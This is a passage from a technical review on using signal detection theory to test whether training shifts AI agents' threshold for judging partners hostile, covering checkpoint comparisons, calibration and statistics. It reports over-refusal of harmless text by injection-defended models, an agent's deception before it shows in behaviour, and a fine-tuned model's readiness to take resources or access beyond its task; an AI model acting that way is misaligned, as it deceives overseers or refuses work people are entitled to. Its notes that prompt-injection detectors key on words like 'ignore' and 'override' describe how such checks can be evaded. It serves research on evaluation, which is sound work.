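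To measure sensitivity as well, the experimenter needs cases where the correct answer is known. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) obtains a d' for models' reports about their own computation by altering the computation in some runs and only pretending to alter it in others. Reporting a change is a hit if the computation was altered and a false alarm if it wasn't. If the experimenter set the partners' intent, they could compute a separate d' for the probe and for the agent's answers. A much higher d' for the probe would mean that the agent was losing information between its representation and its answer.

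### What a model represents and what it uses

Other recent experiments find that models can represent an intention without acting on it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who had made something and wanted either praise or criticism. The messages came in pairs that ended with the same words, and only an earlier clause revealed what the sender wanted. Probes identified the sender's wish almost perfectly in all six models, even in phrasings the probes had not been trained on, whereas a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

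Three of the six models nonetheless often gave unwanted feedback. When someone wanted praise, they complied only 57% to 65% of the time, and steering raised this to between 85% and 98%. A model can evidently recognise what someone wants without acting on it in its reply. The intentions here were friendly, but the same design could be used to study hostility by ending a partner's message with the same words after a clause that suggests either sabotage or a mistake.

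The direction that best reveals a property is not always the one that controls behaviour. Kwon could not steer the model using the difference between average activations at the layer where the probe worked best, but succeeded with another direction at a later layer. Wu and Shi could steer with the difference between averages, but not with the probe's own direction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it. In *SafeDepth*, a study of how models refuse requests, a probe could detect a harmful request at a middle layer, yet changing one later step could still reverse the refusal. Detecting hostility in an agent's activations is therefore not enough to predict that the agent will accuse anyone.

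Steering sometimes works on agents that carry out longer tasks. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) tested whether an agent's deception can be detected before it appears in behaviour, and steering turned 56% of a selected set of deceptive runs into honest ones. But this result concerns the agent's own dishonesty, not its judgment of a partner.

A probe can also miss part of what a model represents. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes matched to particular types of deception could do much better than a single general one. Malice may be just as varied, so Wu and Shi's probe, which was trained on examples of grudges and petty revenge among neighbours and colleagues, might fail to detect a partner who sabotages a shared task to win a contract.

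### How general is the charitable reading?

Wu and Shi examined the activations of only one model, using one story. Four Claude models also rated the whistleblower's intent to harm lower than people did when he reported the fraud, but they may have done so for different reasons, and Wu and Shi could not read their activations. The story is also unusual because the suspicious act, reporting fraud, is a public service. An agent whose partner has deleted its files has damage to explain, and may judge the partner less charitably.

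Other studies found similar leanings. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured benevolent interpretations even when playing a malicious character. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models given simple prompts tended to call statements truthful. But the direction can change with the instructions. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave models different psychological theories of lying, and one theory made them more inclined to call messages lies in four of five sets of material. In Payne's nuclear crises, models also treated accidents as deliberate.

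A test for excess hostile readings should therefore also be able to detect too few. Suppose training raised the share of Gemma's answers that name a motive to harm from 1% to 10%. Someone who compared only the two versions of the model would see a tenfold increase in suspicion, even though the new share would be close to people's. To judge whether the increase was an improvement, we would need to know how many of the accusations were correct, which we can't learn by comparing the new share with the earlier version's or the human average.

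## Training experiments and checkpoint comparisons

The stages of *post-training* turn a pretrained language model, which has only learned to continue texts, into an assistant or agent. If an agent accuses its partners more often after post-training, the training may have lowered its criterion, reduced its sensitivity, or both. Researchers have studied such effects by training models to change in a particular way and by comparing *checkpoints*, the copies of a model saved during training.

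These experiments concern tools, authorship, a robot, moral dilemmas and malicious instructions. They show how training can change a model's judgments, but none measures its effect on judgments of a partner's intent, such as whether the partner is hostile.

### Moving a criterion into the weights

Dong and colleagues showed with four open models that training can move a criterion with little effect on sensitivity. They began by subtracting each model's average activations on questions it had answered "No" from its average on questions it had answered "Yes". They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this difference to its activations, which made it more likely to approve of using a tool. They chose the multiple that moved the crossing point furthest while keeping the slope and d' close to their original values.

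Dong and colleagues then used the steered model as the teacher for an unsteered copy of itself, a method they call *criterion distillation*. Given the same questions, the copy learned, through a small set of added weights, to give each possible answer the same probability as the teacher did, without being given the correct answers. After training, the copy needed no steering because the shift was in its weights. They trained on half of FLIPACT's questions and tested on the other half, which shared no tools or situations with the first.

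| Model | Slope before | Slope after | Crossing point before | Crossing point after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 | 59% | 62% |

None of the slopes changed significantly. A further test confirmed that any change was small for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b. It could not confirm this for the other two models, and Mistral's slope may really have fallen.

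To test whether any disturbance of the activations could have a similar effect, the researchers also trained copies from teachers steered by the same amount in a random direction. These copies' crossing points moved at most a fifth as far. Stronger random steering either left the crossing point in place or made the model give the same answer to every question.

Qwen3-8B went from being too reluctant to judge something hostile to being too ready to do so, by almost as much. Its accuracy still rose by four points, so accuracy alone would not have shown the reversal.

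The shift carried over to six other tests of when to act. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 scored combinations of model and test, while the AUC, available for five of the tests, stayed within .02 of its earlier value. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where a model had been too ready. On one test, Mistral already approved nearly every warranted action, so the shift only added false alarms, and its accuracy dropped by about ten points.

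### How much of the shift was a liking for "Yes"?

When Dong and colleagues reversed the questions, so that "No" meant approval, most of the shift on FLIPACT changed sign. The training had therefore mainly made the models more likely to answer "Yes", whether or not that meant approval.

To find out whether the copies had learned anything beyond saying "Yes" more often, the researchers trained more copies from a different teacher. They altered this teacher only by adding a fixed bonus for "Yes", just large enough that it said "Yes" as often as the steered teacher. They compared the two kinds of copy on two tests that don't use yes-or-no answers. In both models they tried, the copy of the steered teacher moved further towards acting than the copy of the bonus teacher in every run. For Qwen3-8B, though, the bonus alone produced half to three quarters of the steered copy's shift. On the four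 yes-or-no tests, the bonus had at least as much effect as steering.

### Training on correct answers

Dong and colleagues also trained the same four models on FLIPACT's correct answers. Slopes rose to between 1.09 and 1.56, and accuracy rose to between 78% and 83%. The crossing points moved much closer to zero, to between −0.41 and +0.18.

Part of the shift in the crossing point is a side effect of better discrimination, because the crossing point follows c divided by d'. If d' had grown in proportion to the slope and c had stayed the same, Qwen3-8B's crossing point would have fallen from 2.33 to about 1.0. It fell to −0.02, so c must have changed too. This is expected, because training on correct answers penalizes both misses and false alarms, so a model does best when it loses its bias as well as learning the distinction.

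The improved sensitivity did not carry over to the other tests, where d' rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers caused changes of similar size. If the same is true of judgments of hostility, an agent trained to recognise sabotage in one company's logs may be no better at recognising it in another company's.

### Authorship judgments before and after post-training

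Ordinary post-training can change judgments that its developers never considered. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock studied one such judgment, whether a person or an AI had written a text. He compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The texts, all in German, were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

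Laubrock subtracted the log-probability a model gave to "human" from the one it gave to "AI", and averaged this score over both orders of the answers. He then computed the AUC and converted it with the formula

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

This version of d' doesn't depend on where the model switches from one answer to the other. That was essential because in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

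On the same prompt, post-training lowered d' in 14 of 18 comparisons, and by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fall was 0.29 with two more wordings included, but d' fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

For three of the base models, developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Most of the loss occurred during *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and OLMo 2 from −0.12 to −0.50, and the later stages made little difference. One version of OLMo 3 was an exception, as its judgments of chat messages got worse only in the next stage, when it learned from preferences between pairs of answers.

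The models still encoded the difference between the two kinds of text. Probes separated the two kinds with a median d' of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspapers and 3.70 for summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did about as well or better, so most of the information was in ordinary vocabulary and style.

Laubrock also tested probes trained on one version of a model on the other version. At positions within the text, d' fell by at most 0.15 on average. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it fell by between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper layers. So post-training had hardly changed how the models represented the text, as far as the probes could detect, but had reorganised how they used it when answering. In four of the six model families, even a new probe at the last position found less information after post-training than before in at least one set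 of texts.

Swapping internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus gave similar results. In the middle layers, swapping the states for the text did not affect the judgments, but swapping those for the question and answer cue transferred the change in judgments. In Apertus, swapping the states for the text in earlier layers transferred part of the change, so its representation of the text had also changed somewhat.

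### Rankings in reverse

Some d' values were negative. Post-trained Qwen3 scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which corresponds to an AUC of about .24. Given one human-written text and one AI-written text, it would rate the human text as more AI-like about three times out of four.

Shifting the criterion doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can neither cause nor correct a reversed ranking. If an agent gave attacks lower hostility scores than accidents, raising its criterion would make it stop judging attackers as hostile before it stopped judging innocent partners that way.

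Post-training did not create all of these reversals. The Qwen3 base model already scored −0.36 on the newspapers and −0.68 on the chats.

A likely cause is that the same cue can mean opposite things in different kinds of text. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspapers to the chats, it ranked them in reverse. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and difficult sentences as signs of AI, but in these chats the AI wrote less formally than the students. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, though he could not test this directly.

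With 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 conditions with chats and 4 of 6 with summaries. But the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons, so a mistaken idea of AI writing that examples can correct explains at most part of the problem.

### Stated base rates

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough to measure both c and d', this information reliably changed c every time and d' only 3 times, roughly as signal detection theory predicts.

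The size of the response changed with post-training. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge's score should rise by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, for every text. If we treat a model's score as its log-odds and assume it responds equally to both figures, we can calculate the share it effectively uses when the stated share is 80%.

| | Shift in nats | Share acted on when told 80% |
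|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 80% |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 52% to 67% |
| Five post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 86% to over 99% |

The sixth post-trained model, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21 nats, almost the same as its base model.

If judgments of hostility changed in the same way, a remark that most partners in a market are hostile might have little effect on a base model but lead its post-trained version to accuse nearly everyone. The post-trained model's criterion would have shifted a lot, though it might still distinguish hostile acts from harmless ones just as well.

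The size of the shift depends on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named the human share first, the shift in post-trained Gemma 3 4B dropped from 10.65 to 5.61 nats. Post-trained models also gave more extreme scores in general. Relative to the spread of scores among texts of the same kind, the stated share's influence grew after post-training in five of six families, but by much less than it did in nats. With the human share named first, a wording Laubrock tried on three families, its influence grew only in Gemma 3 4B.

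### A judgment that post-training repaired

Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgment. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements were true, such as one saying that the Indian city of Bokaro is not in China. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. The models' answers did not always separate them as well, as these d' values show (4.54 is the highest value the test could measure).

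| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | no checkpoint | 4.54 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models labeled nearly every statement false. They seem to have responded to whether the city and country matched without accounting for the "not", since a probe trained on plain statements ranked false negated statements above true ones. Supervised fine-tuning corrected their answers. Most of the correction first appeared in the representation of the statement itself in OLMo 2, and mainly at the answer cue in Apertus.

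The training data may explain why the two judgments changed in opposite directions. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false in OLMo 2's supervised data and estimated about 2,300 in Apertus's. He found no requests to judge whether a text came from a person or an AI. Post-training may therefore improve the judgments it includes examples of and disturb others, but a search of two datasets can't establish that.

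### Adding 1,994 judgments

Laubrock tested the idea directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In three conditions, he added 1,994 judgments of whether German news texts were written by AI. The labels were correct in the first condition, followed a stereotype in the second (the more formal texts were labelled AI regardless of who wrote them), and were random in the third. Two comparison conditions added either no judgments or an unrelated question about the same texts. The table gives the resulting d', averaged over three training runs.

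| Added judgments | New texts like those in training | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Unrelated question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of newspapers and summaries but made its judgments of chats worse than chance. The probes found nearly as much information about the chats as before training, so the model had learned to use the wrong part of it. Its scores for individual chats correlated at .68 with those of a news-trained probe from the base model. When the model was trained on random labels, the correlation was only .04.

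An agent trained on correctly labelled attacks in server logs could become worse at judging hostility in conversations. A test that used only server logs would show a high d' and fail to detect this decline.

Random labels also affected the model's criterion, which ranged from −1.10 to +2.33 across the three runs. Judgment training on uninformative labels can evidently leave a model strongly biased in either direction, and the direction may depend on chance. A developer who finds a shifted criterion after a single training run should repeat the run before attributing the shift to the data.

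This experiment shows that adding judgments to the fine-tuning data can change how a model uses what it represents. It doesn't explain the original decline, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline. Laubrock used only about 2% of OLMo 2's original conversations and trained a small set of added weights, whereas the official fine-tuning updated the whole model.

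### Lost calibration or lost ranking

An agent's probabilities can also become wrong while their order stays nearly right. Suppose an agent reports a 10% chance of hostility for typical accidents and 40% for typical attacks, and its developers set it to lock out any partner it rates above 25%. If further training raises these figures to 30% and 60%, the agent will lock out partners after typical accidents too. It still ranks the cases correctly, so raising the threshold to 45% would stop those lockouts and keep the ones after typical attacks.

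Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, produced a change of this kind in a small language model. The model predicted the result of a simulated robot pushing a cube past an object it should not touch, giving a probability to each of 12 outcomes, nine of them hazards. The researchers knew the true probabilities because they simulated every push under 80 combinations of hidden conditions, such as friction. At the start, the model's hazard probabilities were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average in new layouts.

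They then trained it on comparisons. A truthful judge saw two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. The *Bradley-Terry* objective, a standard way to learn from such choices, minimises

−log [p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser))]

The judge can prefer an outcome that never occurred. Suppose the cube reaches its target safely, and the judge has to choose between "reached the target but touched the object" and "touched the object and fell off the table". Neither happened, but the first is closer to the truth, so training raises its probability relative to the second. In the main runs, the model ended up with about 40% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. Training on the same comparisons with a different objective, which took the judge's rule into account, avoided this distortion.

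Before the comparisons, the researchers had set a threshold of 23%, above which the robot would not push. At this threshold, the share of pushes it wrongly rejected rose from 1.7% to about 13%, while the share it wrongly allowed fell from 3.7% to zero. If a success scores 1 point, a hazard loses 3 points and a rejected push scores nothing, the average score per decision fell from 0.132 to 0.103. Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% restored the score to about 0.13, so most of the loss came from worse calibration. The model also became worse at choosing the best of several pushes, which involves no threshold, so its ranking had become slightly worse too.

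The harm from the distortion depended on the setting. Nearly half of the misplaced probability was on physically impossible outcomes that counted as hazards. When the researchers excluded these, using the old threshold lost less than 0.01 points per decision on average. When the penalty for a hazard was 9 points instead of 3, the extra caution helped at the main training size. Developers often use related objectives in post-training, but usually with a reference model that limits how far the trained model can move. Shi and colleagues did not test that version.

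Both this model and Laubrock's reversed judges would raise too many false alarms with a badly placed threshold. Moving the threshold would correct most of this model's errors but cannot correct the reversed judges. Developers need cases with known answers to set the new threshold correctly, and they may lack them if they chose comparisons because such cases were hard to get.

### Fine-tuning and the preference for "no"

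404 Media illustrates another bias with two questions about what to do if you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The first is whether you would leave the call to help, and the second is whether you would stay on the call instead of helping. A model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this preference for "no" in most of the models they tested, but not in people. To find its source, they compared versions of Llama 3.1. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the version trained as a chatbot had a strong yes-no bias, but the pretrained model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, did not. The bias therefore seems to come from something about chatbot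 training rather than from fine-tuning in general, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

The base models that called nearly every negated statement false show that a preference for the negative answer can also exist before post-training. The format of the question affects this preference too. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in English, changing the answer options from A and B to "yes" and "no" increased answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203% across five models.

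Newer models have more varied biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models on moral dilemmas and separated three influences on their answers: the answer word, the order of the options, and a preference for the affirmative verdict whatever letter or symbol stands for it. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of .70 towards the word "no" and .21 towards the option printed last, but no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but had a preference of .42 for the affirmative verdict when the options had neutral labels.

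Huang did not compare models before and after training, so these biases may have come from any stage. They matter for checkpoint comparisons because opposing biases can offset each other in answers to a yes-or-no question. For example, training might remove a bias against the word "yes" but leave a bias toward affirmative verdicts. The agent would then answer "yes, it was an attack" more often, although it had not become more suspicious.

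Post-training may also make models more responsive to cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compared base and post-trained models from five families on prompts containing a cue that favoured a particular answer. The cue barely shifted the base models' activations beyond the effect of the question itself, but left a much stronger signal in the post-trained models. Adding an alarmed message from another agent, as suggested earlier, would show whether a model's judgments of hostility follow such cues.

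### Detectors that react to attack-like words

The work closest to judgments of hostility is on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page, document or message. Developers train detectors to flag these instructions or train the agent itself to refuse them. Both must distinguish hostile text from harmless text, but they judge a passage rather than a partner's intent.

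Words such as "ignore" and "override" are common in both attacks and ordinary manuals. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test for the resulting false alarms. It consists of harmless sentences, written by language models, containing words that rank much higher in frequency among attacks than among harmless texts.

High false-alarm rates on such sentences could mean that a detector has a low criterion or that it relies on a poor cue. Suppose a detector flags a text if and only if it contains one of these words, and that 90% of attacks contain one. The table shows how this detector would score on two sets of harmless texts.

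| Harmless texts containing such a word | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | .90 | .01 | 3.6 | +0.5 |
| 60% | .90 | .60 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

The detector looks excellent and slightly cautious on the first set but poor and too quick to flag inputs on the second, even though it applies the same rule to both. A negative c on a test full of attack-like words therefore does not prove that the criterion is low.

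A better test is to remove the words and see whether the false alarms stop. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with five detectors and 113 harmless texts in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. The last column below shows each change in standard deviations of evidence, calculated by subtracting the z values of the two rates.

| Detector | False alarms with the words | False alarms without them | Effect of the words |
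|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 0.9 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | 0.8 |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% | 0.3 |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% | 0.3 |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% | less than 0.1 |

The words carry about the same weight for ProtectAIv2 and PromptGuard2, although in percentage points they seem to affect ProtectAIv2 three times as much. PromptGuard2's false alarms came almost entirely from this cue. Deepset and FMOPS flagged most of the texts even without the words, and they also flagged about 65% of ordinary harmless texts. This suggests a very low criterion or very little sensitivity, but we can't tell which because Li and colleagues don't give matching hit rates.

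LakeraGuard fits neither description. It flagged 48% of the texts without the words but only 9% of ordinary harmless texts, so something other than the words must have caused the extra flags.

Li and colleagues also compared two open models before and after training to resist injections. They used two training methods, SecAlign and StruQ.

| Model | Ordinary harmless texts refused | Harmless texts with attack-like words refused |
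|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence training | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral, no defence training | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0% |

Llama 3 became less likely to refuse ordinary texts and more likely to refuse those with attack-like words. A lower criterion would have raised both rates, so the training must have changed what the model took as evidence. In Mistral, StruQ raised both rates by about one standard deviation (1.1 and 0.9), as a lower criterion would. The same training can therefore cause different faults in different models. The right-hand column covers only 113 texts, though, so the difference between 7.1% and 15.9% is ten texts.

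A text's position also served as a cue. When Li and colleagues put two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt, Llama 3 trained with the StruQ defence refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without defence training, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as a likely attack. An agent with a similar tendency might flag a partner's latest message as suspicious because it comes last in the log.

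Other tests confirm that the cue can be more complicated than a single word. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts containing words like "ignore", whether or not they were about security. A model trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of the general texts but 45% to 65% of those about security, so it reacted mainly to the combination of such words and a security topic. These rates are much higher than those Li and colleagues reported, but the test had only 61 texts.

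Detectors can also flag texts more often when they contain more attack-like words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that a detector called Granite flagged 1.8% of NotInject texts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma flagged none of the texts, possibly because it rarely flags anything.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms of either kind. But if a detector relies on a poor cue, such as words common in attacks, raising its threshold also lets through attacks that avoid those words. Training on harmless texts that contain the words, as *CAPTURE* (2025) did, targets the detector's reliance on them. This training may not be enough, since *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found no published remedy that had eliminated such false alarms on real harmless texts about security.

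## How to test whether training moved the threshold for hostility

If an agent accuses its partners more often after a round of training, its developers can compare checkpoints from before and after to find out whether the training lowered the agent's criterion, damaged its sensitivity or did something else. Nobody has run a complete test of this kind on judgments of hostility, but researchers have tried most of the steps on other judgments.

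| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Write cases of graded strength in which the partner's intent is known | Tried for tools by Dong and colleagues; a proposal for hostility |
| 2. Give both checkpoints identical prompts | Tried for authorship in *Represented but misread* |
| 3. Ask with both orders of the answers | Tried for authorship in the same study |
| 4. Reverse the wording of the question | Tried for tools, before and after training |
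| 5. Ask for a probability and an action in separate conversations | Tried for emergency triage, but not before and after training |
| 6. Vary the stated costs and base rate | Base rates tried before and after post-training; costs tried only on finished models |

### Cases and prompts

Records from the repeated game, set in realistic messages and logs, would provide cases with known intent and a computed evidence score. The cases should be hard enough that both checkpoints make mistakes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock raised the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80%. In 24 of 72 comparisons, c did not move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Such uniform answers would also hide the effect of training, unless the experimenter recorded the model's scores for both answers.

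Identical prompts are hard to arrange if the earlier checkpoint is a base model. Assistants normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, but base models have not learned to use one. Laubrock therefore gave both versions plain text. Putting the same question in the template lowered post-trained Gemma 3 12B's d' on textbook summaries from 0.68 to 0.27, a bigger drop than post-training caused on average.

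The order of the answers matters even more. OLMo 2's base model called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. Across all models, changing the order moved c by 0.78 on average, and adding a sentence about the base rate moved it by 0.42, whatever rate the sentence stated. A developer looking for a shift of 0.3 should average over both orders. To measure the effect of a base rate, the developer should compare two prompts that state different rates, because a comparison with a prompt that states none would also include the effect of adding the sentence.

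Wording can also change the apparent effect of training on d'. When Laubrock put the question before the text, the measured effect of post-training changed by 0.30 on average, compared with a typical size of 0.43. The experimenter needs several phrasings, some of them reversed, to avoid mistaking a quirk of one prompt for an effect of training.

If the agent can reason before answering, the experimenter should test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and then asked, among other things, whether it would take resources or access that its task did not require. When three quarters of the advice was subtly harmful, the model declined about as often as a copy trained only on correct advice if it reasoned first, but 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off.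 Reasoning for 256 tokens (words or word fragments) hid about four fifths of the change. A lowered threshold for hostility might likewise go unnoticed until an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

Kaplan also checked the measurement itself by having every version of the model answer every question twice. The two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. On the questions about resources and access, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. To confirm that the measurement responded to real changes, Kaplan trained versions on known proportions of harmful advice. A hostility test could do the same with a model whose criterion the experimenter had moved on purpose, for example by criterion distillation.

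Comparing the agent before and after training shows that something changed, but not which part of the training caused the change. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone cut Llama 3.1's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points. If Kaplan had compared the versions trained on harmful advice with the original model, Kaplan would have mistaken an effect of fine-tuning in general for an effect of the harmful advice. Developers who suspect that a particular set of examples caused the change should train a second copy without them, for the same length of time, and compare the two copies.

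### One regression for both changes

With the answers collected, a probit regression estimates the change in c and the change in d' together:

P("hostile") = Φ(b0 + b1S + b2T + b3ST)

Here S is +1/2 for hostile cases and −1/2 for harmless ones, and T is 0 before training and 1 after. Φ is the inverse of z, so it converts a distance on the bell curve back into a share. The expression in brackets is therefore z(H) for hostile cases and z(FA) for harmless ones.

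| | z(H) | z(FA) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | b0 + b1/2 | b0 − b1/2 |
| After training | b0 + b2 + (b1 + b3)/2 | b0 + b2 − (b1 + b3)/2 |

Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) gives d', which is b1 before training and b1 + b3 after it. Averaging z(H) and z(FA) and reversing the sign gives c, which is −b0 before training and −(b0 + b2) after it. So b3 is the change in d', and b2 is minus the change in c. A positive b2 means the agent has become more inclined to answer "hostile".

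If training turned the reference agent (H = .84, FA = .16) into Agent Y (H = .93, FA = .31), b2 would be 0.49 and b3 would be −0.02. The criterion would have fallen by about half a standard deviation, and sensitivity would have barely changed.

Psychologists already use regressions in this way to compare groups of people. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* compares students with and without dyslexia on how well their confidence separates correct spellings from errors. A main effect of group, which corresponds to b2, means the groups used different criteria. An interaction between group and trial type, which corresponds to b3, means they differed in discrimination. The students gave three levels of confidence, so the researchers used an ordinal version of the regression, which estimates one criterion for each boundary between levels. An experimenter could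 use the same version for an agent's ratings.

What the intercept measures depends on how S is coded. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, a study of when people expect antibiotics, codes the two kinds of case as 1 and 0. The intercept is then minus the distance of the criterion from the average case without a signal, whereas c is measured from the midpoint. Suppose training turned the reference agent into Agent X, which has the same c but half the d'. With S coded as +1/2 and −1/2, b2 is 0 and b3 is −1. With S coded as 1 and 0, b3 is still −1, but b2 is 0.5, which a developer could easily mistake for a lower criterion.

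### Answers to the same case

The regression treats every answer as independent, but an accident that looks like sabotage will probably look suspicious to both checkpoints and under every wording. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, warn that the usual analyses of accuracy in lie-detection research overlook important sources of variability, and recommend signal detection models with random effects instead. For an agent, the experimenter would add two random effects for each case i:

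P("hostile") = Φ(b0 + b1S + b2T + b3ST + u_i + v_iT)

The first, u_i, is how much more hostile case i looks than other cases of its kind. The second, v_i, is how much more than average the training raised the agent's readiness to call that case hostile. The regression assumes that each follows a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width from repeated answers to the same case under different wordings and answer orders. If training affected some cases far more than others, v_i varies widely and the estimate of b2 is less certain, because a new set of cases might give a different average.

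*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) gives step-by-step instructions for fitting signal detection models by regression. Adding random effects makes the coefficients larger, because they are then in units of the variation within a case. If the cases of each kind have a standard deviation of 0.75 on that scale, a d' of 2 computed from the overall rates becomes 2.5. Developers should compare only estimates from the same form of regression.

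### How many cases

The standard error of z for a rate p, measured on n independent cases, is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(z(p))

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the reference agent's rates and 200 cases of each kind, this is 0.107. Because c is half the sum of two such values with the sign reversed, its standard error is 0.075. Because d' is their difference, its standard error is 0.15, twice as large. Comparing two checkpoints multiplies both by √2, which gives about 0.11 for the change in c and 0.21 for the change in d'.

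A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. With 200 hostile and 200 harmless cases per checkpoint, that is a change of 0.3 in c or 0.6 in d'.

These figures assume 400 separate cases. Kaplan asked most questions in six paraphrases and found that the correlation between answers to the paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the 400 prompts are paraphrases of fewer cases and the variance triples, the smallest detectable shift in c rises from 0.3 to about 0.5. Giving both checkpoints the same cases reduces the standard errors of the changes, by roughly 30% if the checkpoints' answers to a case correlate at about .5. To account for both effects, the experimenter can resample whole cases, with all their wordings and both checkpoints' answers, and recompute the changes each time.

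### Showing that sensitivity stayed the same

In the example of the reference agent and Agent Y, b3 is −0.02, with a standard error of 0.22 at the new rates. The change is far from significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.45 to +0.42. The data are therefore compatible with a fall in d' from 2 to about 1.5, which would be a serious loss.

Developers who treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no change will often wrongly conclude that only the criterion moved. Suppose training lowered both the criterion (c) and sensitivity (d') by 0.4. With 200 cases of each kind, developers would detect the change in c about 96% of the time, but the change in d' only 47% of the time.

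An equivalence test avoids this mistake. The developers decide in advance how large a change in d' they can tolerate, say 0.3. (With c at 0, a fall from 2 to 1.7 adds about four false alarms per 100 harmless cases and four misses per 100 hostile ones.) They conclude that sensitivity stayed the same only if the whole 90% interval for the change lies between −0.3 and +0.3. They use a 90% interval because they test each limit separately at the 5% level. In the example, the interval runs from −0.38 to +0.35, so they can't draw that conclusion. Kaplan reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the interval, here ±0.38, and lets readers judge whether it is small enough.

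| Cases of each kind per checkpoint | Shift in c detected 80% of the time | Change in d' detected 80% of the time | Limits on d' confirmed 80% of the time if it did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
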